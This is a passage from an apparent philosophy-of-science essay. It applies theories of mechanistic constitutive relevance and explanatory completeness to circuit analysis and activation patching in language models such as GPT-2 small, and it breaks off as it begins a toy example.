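The criterion concerns evidence for a fact about causal betweenness. On the view of Craver and colleagues, φ belongs to the mechanism because ψin helps to produce φ and φ helps to produce ψout. Hans Reichenbach had tried in 1956 to define betweenness by probabilities alone. Roughly, an event lies between a cause and an effect if it makes the effect more probable than the cause does, and if the cause adds no further information about the effect once we know that the event has occurred. That definition would not work for the toy network of the previous section. There, y always comes on when x does, so the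 probability of y given x is already 1, and not even A, which carries the signal, could raise it. Craver and colleagues instead require a productive process linking the three events, though they leave open what production is.

Betweenness is the underlying fact, so experiments of these three types are only one way to discover it. Timing and wiring can also help. The experiments also miss some parts, such as a kidney whose twin takes over its work and the bottom bracket of a bicycle. Craver and colleagues therefore offer the criterion as sufficient but not necessary.

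### Why a network suits this criterion

A biologist has to decide where the worm's reversal begins and then find out what connects the tap to the muscles. In a language model, the prompt and the logits are the exact start and end of the behaviour, and the computation graph contains every route between them. The order of the layers rules out many candidates before any experiment, since a component cannot affect anything computed before it.

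Ordinary patching provides all three experiments, although interpretability researchers devised it for other purposes. Noising tests CR1i, denoising tests CR1e, and recording the component on both prompts tests CR2\*.

Causal betweenness also gives patching studies the premise they need to infer from a component's indirect effect that it is part of the mechanism. Craver and colleagues say that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation, so on their view a component that mediates between prompt and logits is part of the mechanism. They call this convergence with the statistical literature on mediation "a desired outcome, not a result to be shunned".

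Where the process begins and ends is less obvious when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If ψin is the user's question and ψout is the final answer, the written reasoning lies between them and can pass all the experiments. If ψin is all the text that precedes the answer, the reasoning is part of the input. A calculator that the model calls along the way raises the same issue, because Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement that φ be part of a given system. Researchers who study such models have to specify where the process begins before they can identify its parts.

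### What the new criterion gives up

Baumgartner and Casini replied in 2025 that using matched interlevel experiments means giving up both aims of Craver's original criterion. The criterion was supposed to describe a relation other than causation and to separate the parts that belong to a mechanism from those that do not.

Their first complaint is that constitution has turned into causation, because in the new experiments φ causally depends on ψin and ψout causally depends on φ. The phenomenon never changes. If it is a relation between inputs and outputs, tapping the worm's head only selects one of the inputs. To change the phenomenon, an experimenter would have to change which outputs follow which inputs, for example by rewiring the worm's brain. For a language model, this would mean changing the weights, since a new prompt doesn't change the relation between prompts and answers.

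They are right about the experiments, but it does not follow that being part of a mechanism is a causal relation. The tenth mile of a marathon is part of the race because it lies between the start and the finish, but it does not cause the race. Craver and colleagues can likewise say that φ is part of ψ because it stands in causal relations to ψin and ψout. The outcome of this dispute matters little to circuit researchers, who want to know which components produce the model's answer from the prompt. Few of them need a special non-causal kind of explanation.

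The second complaint matters more to them. The four conditions are sufficient for relevance but not necessary, so a component that fails one may still be relevant. The criterion therefore cannot be used to exclude the blood-flow changes that accompany a cognitive task, which Craver had excluded in 2007, or to show that an explanation includes something irrelevant. A researcher could add any number of heads to a circuit, and their failing the tests would not count against the circuit. For the same reason, the criterion can never establish that nothing is missing from a circuit.

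The thesis about betweenness covers what the criterion leaves out, though, because a component that the input cannot affect, or that cannot affect the output, is not causally between them. Baumgartner and Casini themselves point out that research on causal discovery already has methods for finding the structure between two variables, and they ask why anyone needs a new criterion for it.

Part of the trouble is that betweenness has several possible meanings. The simplest is the path reading, on which φ lies between ψin and ψout if it is on a causal path from ψin to ψout. CR2\* establishes the part of the path from ψin to φ, and either CR1i or CR1e establishes the part from φ to ψout. So on this reading, one of the bottom-up experiments is redundant. Matching is also redundant, because a path exists as long as some value of each variable makes a difference to the next.

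For circuits, requiring the extra experiment is worse than redundant, because it leaves undecided some components that plainly lie on a path. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where one component needs two earlier ones to be active, each earlier one passes CR1i and CR2\* but fails CR1e. If the later component needs only one of the two, each earlier one passes CR1e but fails CR1i. The full criterion therefore leaves the earlier components undecided in both circuits, whereas requiring CR2\* and either bottom-up experiment would include them in both.

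But the path reading admits far too much in a real transformer. Nearly every head's output changes at least slightly with the prompt, and nearly every head has some replacement value, even if an absurdly large one, that would change the logits. That is enough for a path, so the mechanism for preferring "Paris" to "Rome" would include almost the whole model. Matching would rule out the absurdly large values, which suggests that Craver and colleagues meant something stricter, such as a process in which influence actually passes through φ. Baumgartner and Casini also consider that reading, and construct a case with shifting background conditions in which φ meets all four conditions although no influence ever passes through it.

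### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, which they first published in 2017, takes the impossibility of ideal interventions on a behaviour as the mark of constitution. Whatever changes a behaviour must also change some part of its mechanism. A behaviour and the parts that constitute it are therefore coupled, in the sense that they share causes, and no experiment can break the coupling. In the 2025 version, a part φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V that contains ψ and a set of candidate parts Φ, with φ₁ among them, such that:

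- **Parthood:** whatever the members of Φ jointly do on some occasion is, in space and time, part of an occurrence of ψ.
- **Coupling:** whatever causes ψ in V also causes some member of Φ, which makes it a common cause of the two.
- **Minimality:** Coupling fails if one removes any single member from Φ.
- **No De-Coupling:** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables one adds to V.

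Woodward objects to the phrase "common cause" here because an experimenter can set two ordinary effects of the same cause independently, but cannot do this with a behaviour and its parts. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the label doesn't matter and that "two-path cause" would do as well.

Minimality excludes incidental parts. Starting a car's engine also starts the air conditioning, and a crash can both stop the car and bend the ashtray, so the air conditioning and the ashtray share causes with the car's motion. But starting the engine and crashing also affect the engine, so one can drop the air conditioning and the ashtray from the set and every cause of the motion will still change something that remains.

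The last condition deals with coincidence. Two things may share every cause examined so far without either being part of the other. If so, a wider search should eventually find something that changes only one of them. If the search keeps failing, constitution explains why. A model with common causes and no constitution can reproduce all the correlations, but it does not explain the failure. Baumgartner and Casini therefore call their theory abductive, meaning that one infers constitution as the best explanation of the experimental results.

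In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini had not yet tested their No De-Coupling theory against scientific practice. Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* compared it with mutual manipulability, and Baumgartner and Casini now cite that paper among those that found No De-Coupling closer to what scientists do.

### Both theories on the toy network

The philosophers did not design either theory for neural networks, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions, not from the philosophers themselves. In the toy network, A copies the input x, C is always 1, and the output y is on only if A and C are both on. B also copies x and D is also always 1, but nothing reads either of them.

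A passes all of the matched interlevel experiments. B and D fail CR1i because switching them off leaves y on, and the criterion settles nothing further about them. Read literally, the conditions also admit C, because with x on, setting C to 0 turns y off, setting C to 1 leaves y on, and C is on in the normal run. But Craver and colleagues hold that standing conditions such as C fail top-down tests. To get that result, an experimenter must keep x off while stimulating C, and must compare C in the normal run with C in a control run. Similarly, finding an attention head active on the Eiffel Tower prompt is little evidence that it contributes to the behaviour until someone has checked the head on another prompt.

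To apply No De-Coupling, let ψ be on in any run in which y comes on in response to x. An experimenter can turn ψ off by switching off x, holding A at 0 or setting C to 0. A alone is not coupled to ψ, because setting C to 0 turns ψ off without changing A. C alone is not coupled either, because switching off x turns ψ off without changing C. Each of the three interventions changes A or C, so the two together are coupled to ψ, and since neither can be dropped, both belong to the mechanism. B does not belong, because it is redundant in any set that contains both A and C, and any set that lacks one of them is not coupled to ψ.

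| Component | Matched interlevel experiments | Causal betweenness, path reading | No De-Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, carries the signal | Relevant | Between | Relevant |
| B, mere correlate | No verdict | Not between | Irrelevant |
| C, standing condition | No verdict | Not between | Relevant, if ablating C counts as a cause of ψ |
| D, constant and unread | No verdict | Not between | Irrelevant |

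The verdict on C differs from Baumgartner and Casini's verdict on the bicycle bracket. They exclude the bracket because they think it shares no causes with the bicycle's motion. But removing the bracket changes the bracket and stops the bicycle. Their exclusion works only if such removals don't count among the causes, and none of the four conditions rules them out.

The definition has a deeper problem. So far, the list of parts has left out the gate that computes y from A and C. If an experimenter forces the gate's output to 0, the signal stops even though A and C have not changed, so A and C are no longer coupled to ψ. Adding the gate to the set restores the coupling, but now the gate is enough by itself, because whatever stops the signal at A or C also changes the gate's output. The minimality requirement then excludes A, the component that carries the signal. A transformer has the same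 structure. Adding a vector to the residual stream after the last layer can change the answer without changing any head or MLP block. If the final state of the stream counts as a part, all the other parts are redundant.

A natural repair is to count only the parts that a cause changes directly. Holding A at 0 then counts as a change to A but not to the gate, and the smallest coupled set consists of A, C and the gate. Baumgartner and Gebharter mentioned direct common causes in an earlier sketch of the idea, but the published definition doesn't include the restriction. The air-conditioning example also conflicts with it, because the engine passes the effect on. Circuit researchers who want to use the theory will have to add the restriction themselves.

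### What a circuit researcher can test

A head gets a positive verdict from matched interlevel experiments if it passes CR1i, CR1e and CR2\* on a pair of prompts and its states match. Testing this takes a handful of runs, but those runs cannot show that the head plays the same part on other prompts. Craver and colleagues say that they developed their account for particular events and have not yet extended it to types. A claim about a circuit is nearly always about a type, such as all prompts that ask where a landmark is, so supporting it requires testing a sample of prompts and generalising from the sample to the rest.

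No De-Coupling takes the reverse position. No finite number of experiments can prove that a set of components constitutes a behaviour, because the next intervention might break the coupling, but a single experiment can refute the claim. Suppose someone proposes a circuit for preferring "Paris" to "Rome". A researcher can run the Eiffel Tower prompt, hold every component of the circuit at its normal value and replace the outputs of all the others. If the model now prefers "Rome", the behaviour has changed while the circuit has not, so the circuit is incomplete. In the toy network, this test would show that a circuit containing A and the gate's wiring but not C is incomplete. It would do so only if the researcher replaced C with 0, since mean and resample ablation leave C unchanged.

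The result also depends on how finely the researcher measures the behaviour. If ψ is the exact logit difference, almost any replacement outside the circuit will shift it a little, and every circuit smaller than the whole model fails. If ψ is only whether "Paris" has a higher logit than "Rome", small shifts don't matter and a much smaller circuit may pass. The four conditions cannot determine which of these is the right phenomenon, so the researcher has to specify it before applying them.

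In biology, the search for further causes has no natural end. Baumgartner and Casini recommend varying the manipulations and background conditions as widely as possible, but give no general rule for when to stop. The search is narrower in a neural network, because anything that changes the network's behaviour must act on its input, weights or activations. Researchers can list every place where a cause could enter, though they cannot try every value there.

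Excluding a single head is much harder than refuting a circuit, because each member of a set that is not coupled to the behaviour might still belong to another set that is. The toy network is small enough to check every set. B belongs to eight of the possible sets of A, B, C and D, and none of the eight qualifies, with or without the gate. In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 attention heads belongs to 2¹⁴³ sets of heads, or about 10⁴³. Under this theory, researchers can rule out a head conclusively only if they can tell from the wiring that it cannot affect the answer. Otherwise they can rule it out only tentatively, after a long search has found no set that needs it.

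## Matching: is the component tested in states it really takes?

Matching is the last condition in the criterion of matched interlevel experiments. It requires a component to do the same kind of thing, within overlapping ranges, in the bottom-up experiments as in the top-down one. Without it, a component could pass all three experiments and still contribute nothing to the behaviour.

Craver and colleagues describe how such a mismatch could arise in the roundworm. Suppose that tapping the worm's head makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and a researcher records the neuron as "active". In a separate experiment, the researcher drives the neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes a second, also calls it "active", and sees the worm turn. The researcher has shown that tapping causes bursts and that steady firing causes turning, but not that bursts cause turning.

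In their other case, the activity is the same but the amounts differ. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and making ALML fire far too fast can kill it. A hair never raises the rate that far, so brushing the head can't kill the neuron this way, but someone who ignored the amounts might conclude that it can.

Baumgartner and Casini suggest that Matching is meant to secure what they call the process reading of causal betweenness. This reading requires a causal path from the input through the component to the output, and also a single set of background conditions in which one value of the component is both an effect of the input and a cause of the output. They illustrate the difference between a path and a process with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. If testosterone affects hair growth only below some threshold, and the drug never lowers it that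 far, there is a path from the drug to hair growth but no process.

For an attention head, kind and amount are hard to separate. A head in GPT-2 small writes a vector of 768 numbers, and two vectors of the same magnitude can point in different directions and have unrelated effects. Checking the numbers one at a time can also mislead. If two neurons always have the same value, either 0 or 1, setting one to 0 and the other to 1 gives each a normal value but creates a combination the network never produces.

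### Which ablation keeps a component in its normal states

Read literally, Matching permits any ablation, because it restricts only what the experimenter suppresses, and zeroing a head's output suppresses whatever the head was doing. The literal condition is reasonable for a worm, where a silenced neuron sends nothing, but a zeroed head still sends a signal to later layers. For networks, it makes sense to also require the replacement value to be one the component normally takes.

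Zero ablation usually fails this stronger condition. The main exception is a neuron that outputs zero on most inputs anyway.

Mean ablation can put a component in a state it never takes, because the average of its normal states need not be a normal state. Suppose a head writes +1 in some direction when the repeated name comes first in a sentence and −1 when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, the average is 0, which the head never writes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines an altered activation as divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that inputs of the intended class produce. By this definition, an average can be divergent even when the activations it averages are not. Mean ablation is a good match only for a component whose states cluster around a single value.

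Resample ablation is the best match of the three, because the replacement is a state the component really takes on another input. That input should resemble the original, since a head's output on a line of code may be normal for the model but not for a sentence about landmarks. Even with a similar input, the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt, so the combination of the replaced state and the other activations may be new.

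This stronger condition rules out the only kind of ablation that exposes a standing condition such as C in the earlier toy network. Researchers looking for such parts have to violate the stronger condition, and they should say so. The choice of ablation also affects how published circuits score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ablating a circuit establishes an effect for the chosen ablation on the tested prompts, which is not enough to identify the circuit as the place where the behaviour arises.

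### How patching along a direction can wake a dormant pathway

Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in activation space, not as whole components. To test a direction, they patch only the part of an activation that lies along it. If **v** is a vector of length 1, and *a* and *b* are a component's activations on a source prompt and a base prompt, the patched activation is

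*b* + (**v**·*a* − **v**·*b*)**v**

The patch replaces the base run's value along **v** with the source run's and leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's answer exactly as expected even if the model does not use **v** to produce that answer.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is 0. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

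Now suppose that the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but patching along their equal mix, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same effect as patching h₃. The two activations differ along the mix because they differ in h₁, and that difference doesn't affect the output. The patch adds a multiple of the whole mix, so it also raises h₂ from 0 to 2. The network doubles h₂, which supplies the missing 4.

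On a graph with h₁ horizontal and h₂ vertical, all real activations lie on the horizontal axis. The patch moves an activation along a diagonal, which takes it off that axis. For a diagonal at angle α to the horizontal, the change in h₂ is proportional to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the most effective direction of this kind therefore tends to mix the disconnected and dormant directions equally.

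An MLP block has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything downstream. The same argument applies to any transformer whose MLP hidden layers are wider than its residual stream.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP block of layer 8 is between the two groups but contributes almost nothing.

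Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent, to find directions that, when patched, make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They searched the hidden layer of that MLP block and the residual stream after layer 8. They then split each direction into a connected and a disconnected part. In the residual stream, the connected part is the part that the three main name movers can respond to.

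| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

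A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Replacing only the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, although replacing the whole hidden layer slightly increases that preference. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears without its disconnected part, which cannot affect anything by itself. The residual-stream direction's effect hardly changes without its disconnected part. This direction is also close to the one that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

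Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP block with random weights. They patched the random block and added the resulting change in its output to the real block's output, which reduced the logit difference even more than the original patch had. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must depend on the block's position between the two groups of heads, not on what it computes. Searching for 100-dimensional subspaces instead of single directions did not solve the problem. Patching the MLP subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% when they patched the connected and disconnected parts as separate directions.

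The same thing happened with factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP block could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole hidden layer. This helps explain a puzzling result about ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP block's output weights. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that the edits closely resemble interventions on a single direction and can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

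### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even h₃, the unit that really carries the signal in the copying network, fails it. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

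This result depends on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote and expect it to increase the loss, but it removes the loss. However, the illusory mix of h₁ and h₂ also passes the rescaled test. A network with a single output number has only one connected direction, so the test cannot distinguish between any two candidates. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP blocks, where the output has 768 dimensions.

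Wu and colleagues are right that a direction the model really uses may have a disconnected part, because inputs can make activations vary along directions that later weights ignore. A disconnected part is therefore grounds for suspicion but does not prove that the direction is illusory.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by logit difference, which can fall by half with no change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets about 91% right, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so three components with effects this large would together flip the answer. Both points are fair. A researcher who insisted on changed answers would have rejected the MLP direction, but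 also most single heads in the circuit. Wu and colleagues themselves found that they could not change the answers by patching a direction in any single layer-8 head.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair may only encode "give the source prompt's answer" and probably wouldn't work for other landmarks. But this criticism doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new names, places, objects and sentence templates for testing. It also doesn't explain why a block with random weights would contain such an effective direction.

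### Would matching have caught it?

Craver and colleagues did not write Matching with such patches in mind, and whether a patch passes depends on which values we compare. If we compare only the value along the patched direction, every patch passes, because that value comes from a real run. If we compare all the hidden values together, the illusory patch fails, since (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the copying network. But the patch to h₃ fails too, because it produces (1, 0, 5), while real inputs always make h₁ and h₃ equal. Comparing the units one at a time gives the right answer, because the illusory patch fails on h₂ = 2, which never occurs, and the patch to h₃ passes, since h₁ = 1 and h₃ = 5 both occur.

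That success depends on treating h₁, h₂ and h₃ as the parts. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the axes can make the illusory mix the axis that carries the signal. Patching h₃ then activates an axis that is normally 0. They also acknowledge that the MLP block in GPT-2 might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal but cancel out, in which case the patch would merely separate them. They find this unlikely because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP block between two communicating heads, and it would be strange to find such exact cancellation in so many blocks.

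Matching works better on what a whole component writes to the residual stream, because that output doesn't depend on how we choose axes inside the component. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP block's output along the direction to which the name movers are most sensitive. On ordinary prompts, it varied only weakly with the order of the names, but after the patch it varied strongly and in the opposite direction. A researcher who compared the block's ordinary and patched outputs would have noticed the mismatch.

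An unusual state is not always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless divergence from pernicious divergence, which can arise through a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour under an intervention. In the copying network, the patch to h₃ creates a new combination but activates no hidden pathway, while the illusory patch activates h₂. This distinction is more useful than a ban on every new combination, but we still have to decide which directions count as pathways.

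### Three successful experiments and no influence

Even if the component's states match, the three experiments can mislead when their background conditions differ. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case with an input x, an output y, the component φ that we want to test, and a second component ω on another route. A context, which the input does not affect, determines how they interact:

- ω = x in every context.
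- φ = 1 in context 1, φ = 0 in context 2 and φ = x in context 3.
- y = (ω AND φ) in context 1, y = φ in context 2 and y = ω in context 3.

The input never influences the output through φ. In contexts 1 and 2, φ is stuck at one value whatever the input. In context 3, φ follows the input, but the output ignores φ. Yet each experiment succeeds in one of the contexts:

| Context | Suppress φ with x on | Drive φ with x off | Switch x on and record φ |
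|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y drops to 0: pass | y stays at 0: fail | φ stays at 1: fail |
| 2 | y was already 0: fail | y rises to 1: pass | φ stays at 0: fail |
| 3 | y stays at 1: fail | y stays at 0: fail | φ and y both rise to 1: pass |

An experimenter who ran the suppression experiment in context 1, the stimulation experiment in context 2 and the recording in context 3 would conclude that φ belongs to the mechanism. Matching doesn't prevent this, because the relevant value of φ is 1 in all three successful experiments.

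Circuit researchers can make the same mistake by using a different set of prompts for each experiment. For example, they might ablate a head on hand-written sentences, steer with it on open-ended questions and record it on text from the web. If each set favours a different result, the head can appear to pass every test.

Averaging over one mixed set of prompts can have the same effect. Suppose the three contexts are equally common. Suppressing φ while x is on lowers the share of runs with y on from two thirds to one third. Driving φ while x is off raises that share from 0 to one third. Switching x on raises the share of runs with φ on from one third to two thirds. All three averages suggest a moderate effect, although φ carries no influence from x to y in any run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating the distributions of inputs and interventions over which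 a patching score is averaged. Stating them would show whether the experiments used different prompts, but not that the average mixes contexts in which the component behaves differently.

### Blocking the other route

Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to fix the context, hold ω at the value it would have had without the change, and then change the input. This blocks the route through ω, so if the output still changes, the influence must have passed through φ. In their example, the output never changes in any context, whether x goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the experimenter instead holds φ at 0, the output follows the input in context 3, so the input does influence the output through ω.

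A test should change the input in both directions. If the output needs both φ and ω, switching the input on while holding ω at 0 does not change the output, even though φ carries part of the signal. Switching the input off while holding ω at 1 reveals φ's contribution.

This is a test for causal mediation, so it fits the view in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (Şerban, 2026) that Craver and colleagues' revised framework reduces constitutive relevance to mediation.

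Networks are well suited to the test because the routes are known, the interventions are exact, and using one sentence template for both prompts keeps most of the context fixed. Path patching comes close to what Baumgartner and Casini recommend. The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with one head set to its Colosseum value. The experimenter holds the components on other routes at their Eiffel Tower values so that the change reaches the logits only along the chosen route. If the model's preference for "Paris" falls, the difference between the landmarks affects the answer through that head along that route.

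Even ordinary resample ablation avoids the misleading pass in the three-context example if the replacement comes from the same context. In contexts 1 and 2, φ has the same value for both inputs, so swapping the values changes nothing. In context 3, the value changes but the output doesn't depend on it. Zero ablation and resampling from a context 2 prompt both produce the misleading pass by putting φ into a state it never takes in context 1. Matching would rule out both if it covered replacement values and applied separately within each context.

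Path patching is only an approximation because it blocks routes between components the researcher chooses, and a single head or MLP block may contain several routes. It also conflicts with the strictest form of Matching. To isolate a head, the experimenter has to combine its value from the Colosseum prompt with values from the Eiffel Tower prompt elsewhere, a combination that may never occur on any single prompt. Rejecting all such combinations would make it impossible to isolate any route that normally varies together with another. A more workable rule is to require that each component's value be normal for the context, and then check whether the combination makes any later component write something it never writes on real prompts.

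## What explanatory completeness requires

The tests so far apply to one component at a time, but calling a circuit complete is a claim about the whole set. Craver's 2007 book, as quoted by Baumgartner and Casini, sets a standard for such claims. It says that good constitutive explanations describe "all and only" the component entities, activities, properties and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon. The whole model trivially meets the "all" requirement because it leaves nothing out, but it fails the "only" requirement because it includes irrelevant components. A list of heads cannot meet the standard either, because it leaves out activities and organisation.

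### From sketches to ideal descriptions

Models of a mechanism vary in how much of it they describe. At one extreme, Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) puts purely phenomenal models, which reproduce a system's outputs but describe nothing inside it. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that accurately reproduce the electrical pulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre, but they said they had not explained the pulse. The equations can be read as describing "activation particles" moving in the cell membrane, but no such particles exist.

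A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts but has gaps, which are easy to overlook when filler terms such as "encode", "process" or "represent" cover them. Craver accepts filler terms that everyone knows are placeholders, but objects when people forget this and think they understand the process. Interpretability researchers use the same words. "This head encodes the recipient" is filler, whereas "this head attends to the name that occurs only once and raises its logit" describes an activity.

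A description can leave out detail without being a sketch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts sketches with schemas, such as "DNA → RNA → protein", which is abstract but which biologists know how to fill in. The account of the induction circuit is a schema in this sense, because it describes what both heads do and how one uses the other's output. The bare graph that ACDC returns is closer to a sketch, because someone still has to find out what its nodes do.

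An ideally complete description, at the other extreme, includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks few if any models achieve this, and that one that did would be too unwieldy for prediction and would teach people nothing. In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, Miłkowski (2016) similarly argues that a brain model without idealisation may become as complex as what it is supposed to explain. Interpretability researchers already have this problem. A language model's code and weights specify every part and connection exactly, but they contain a huge number of irrelevant facts along with all the relevant ones, and nobody can read off from them why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

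### Is more detail always better?

Several critics, including Batterman and Rice in 2014, have taken mechanists to believe that adding detail always improves an explanation. Levy argued the same year that mechanists have no place for deliberately sketchy models, and that Hodgkin and Huxley's model may be valuable because it abstracts from the membrane's structure. Craver denies believing that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that his 2006 paper already called ideally complete explanations unwieldy.

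Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer in 2020. They hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast. The question is never just why P happened, but why P happened rather than some alternative P′. Kohár (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their two main principles from an advance version of the paper. In slightly different words, they are:

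- **Salmon-completeness:** the Salmon-complete mechanism for P rather than P′ contains every factor that is constitutively relevant to P rather than P′, and nothing else.
- **More relevant details are better:** if one model contains more of the relevant details about that mechanism than another, it explains P rather than P′ better, other things being equal.

We thus judge any description of a mechanism against the mechanism itself. An incomplete description can still explain something; otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, nobody would ever have explained anything. The entry suggests asking how much explanatory information a model contains, which we can do without knowing what a complete model would include. This works well when one circuit contains everything in another plus one more relevant head, but less well when each circuit has a relevant head that the other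 lacks, because someone then has to decide how much each head counts.

### How to find what a contrast requires

Kohár and Krickel developed the idea into a procedure in 2021. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, illustrate it with a neuron whose electrical pulse always peaks at 30 millivolts. To explain why it peaks there rather than higher:

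1. Identify the whole mechanism behind the actual pulse.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks.
3. Pick the one among these that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two, keeping only the differences that the actual mechanism has from every mechanism in step 2.

The list is the explanation. The restriction in step 4 matters because a difference that explains only why the value is 30 rather than 35 millivolts would not answer the general question. Krickel and colleagues call the procedure a regulative ideal because nobody can survey every possible mechanism in practice.

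A part of the mechanism therefore has no place in the explanation if it would be the same under the alternative. The explanation can also be quite abstract. On one hypothesis, a pulse passes between two groups of neurons because the groups are synchronised. This explanation omits the number of neurons and the length of their fibres, although both are features of the mechanism.

Krickel and colleagues use this to argue that not all abstract terms are fillers. Their main case is a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who modelled each person's brain as a network of 90 regions. Patients tended to do worse on cognitive tests the more connections they had lost in the regions that are normally best connected. This is so far only a correlation. But if the loss does explain the decline, listing every connection in every patient's brain would not improve the explanation, because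 the patients share the loss but differ in their individual connections.

### Do contrasts belong to the world or to the question?

Kohár and Krickel agree that completeness depends on a contrast, but they raise three problems for Craver and Kaplan's version, which treats contrasts as part of the world. They call these problems the Odd Ontology Problem, the Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem and the Ontic Completeness Problem.

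Kohár's 2018 talk illustrates these worries with a car travelling at 90 km/h. We can ask why it is going at 90 rather than 88, rather than 80, or rather than standing still. It would be odd to treat "90 rather than 88" as something happening on the road in addition to the car's going at 90. If every contrast has its own mechanism, the car contains at least three, two of which probably consist of the same parts. The number of mechanisms would be unlimited, since we could contrast 90 with any number of other speeds. It is also awkward to call a mechanism complete, because a mechanism has whatever parts it has, and only a description of it can leave one out.

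Kohár's solution is to separate mechanisms, descriptions, and explanatory texts. Each broadly defined phenomenon has one mechanism, descriptions of that mechanism may be more or less complete, and explanatory texts draw on those descriptions to answer particular why-questions. A request for an explanatory text consists of an actual phenomenon f and a class G of alternatives. The answer names some components of the mechanism for f, along with replacements that would have produced a member of G instead.

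This seems the better way to talk about circuits, because it avoids saying that a model contains a new mechanism for every number someone might compare with its output. But a researcher still can't ignore the contrast. If a search keeps only the components that affect one logit difference, its result can help answer one question but doesn't yet describe the whole mechanism.

### One prompt, three contrasts

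None of these philosophers applies the norm to circuits, so what follows extends their work. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", we might ask why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", why it predicts a name rather than a verb, or why it gives "Mary" the exact probability it does.

Consider an invented model with a vocabulary of three words, "Mary", "John" and "buy". Three components add to their logits, which otherwise start at 0:

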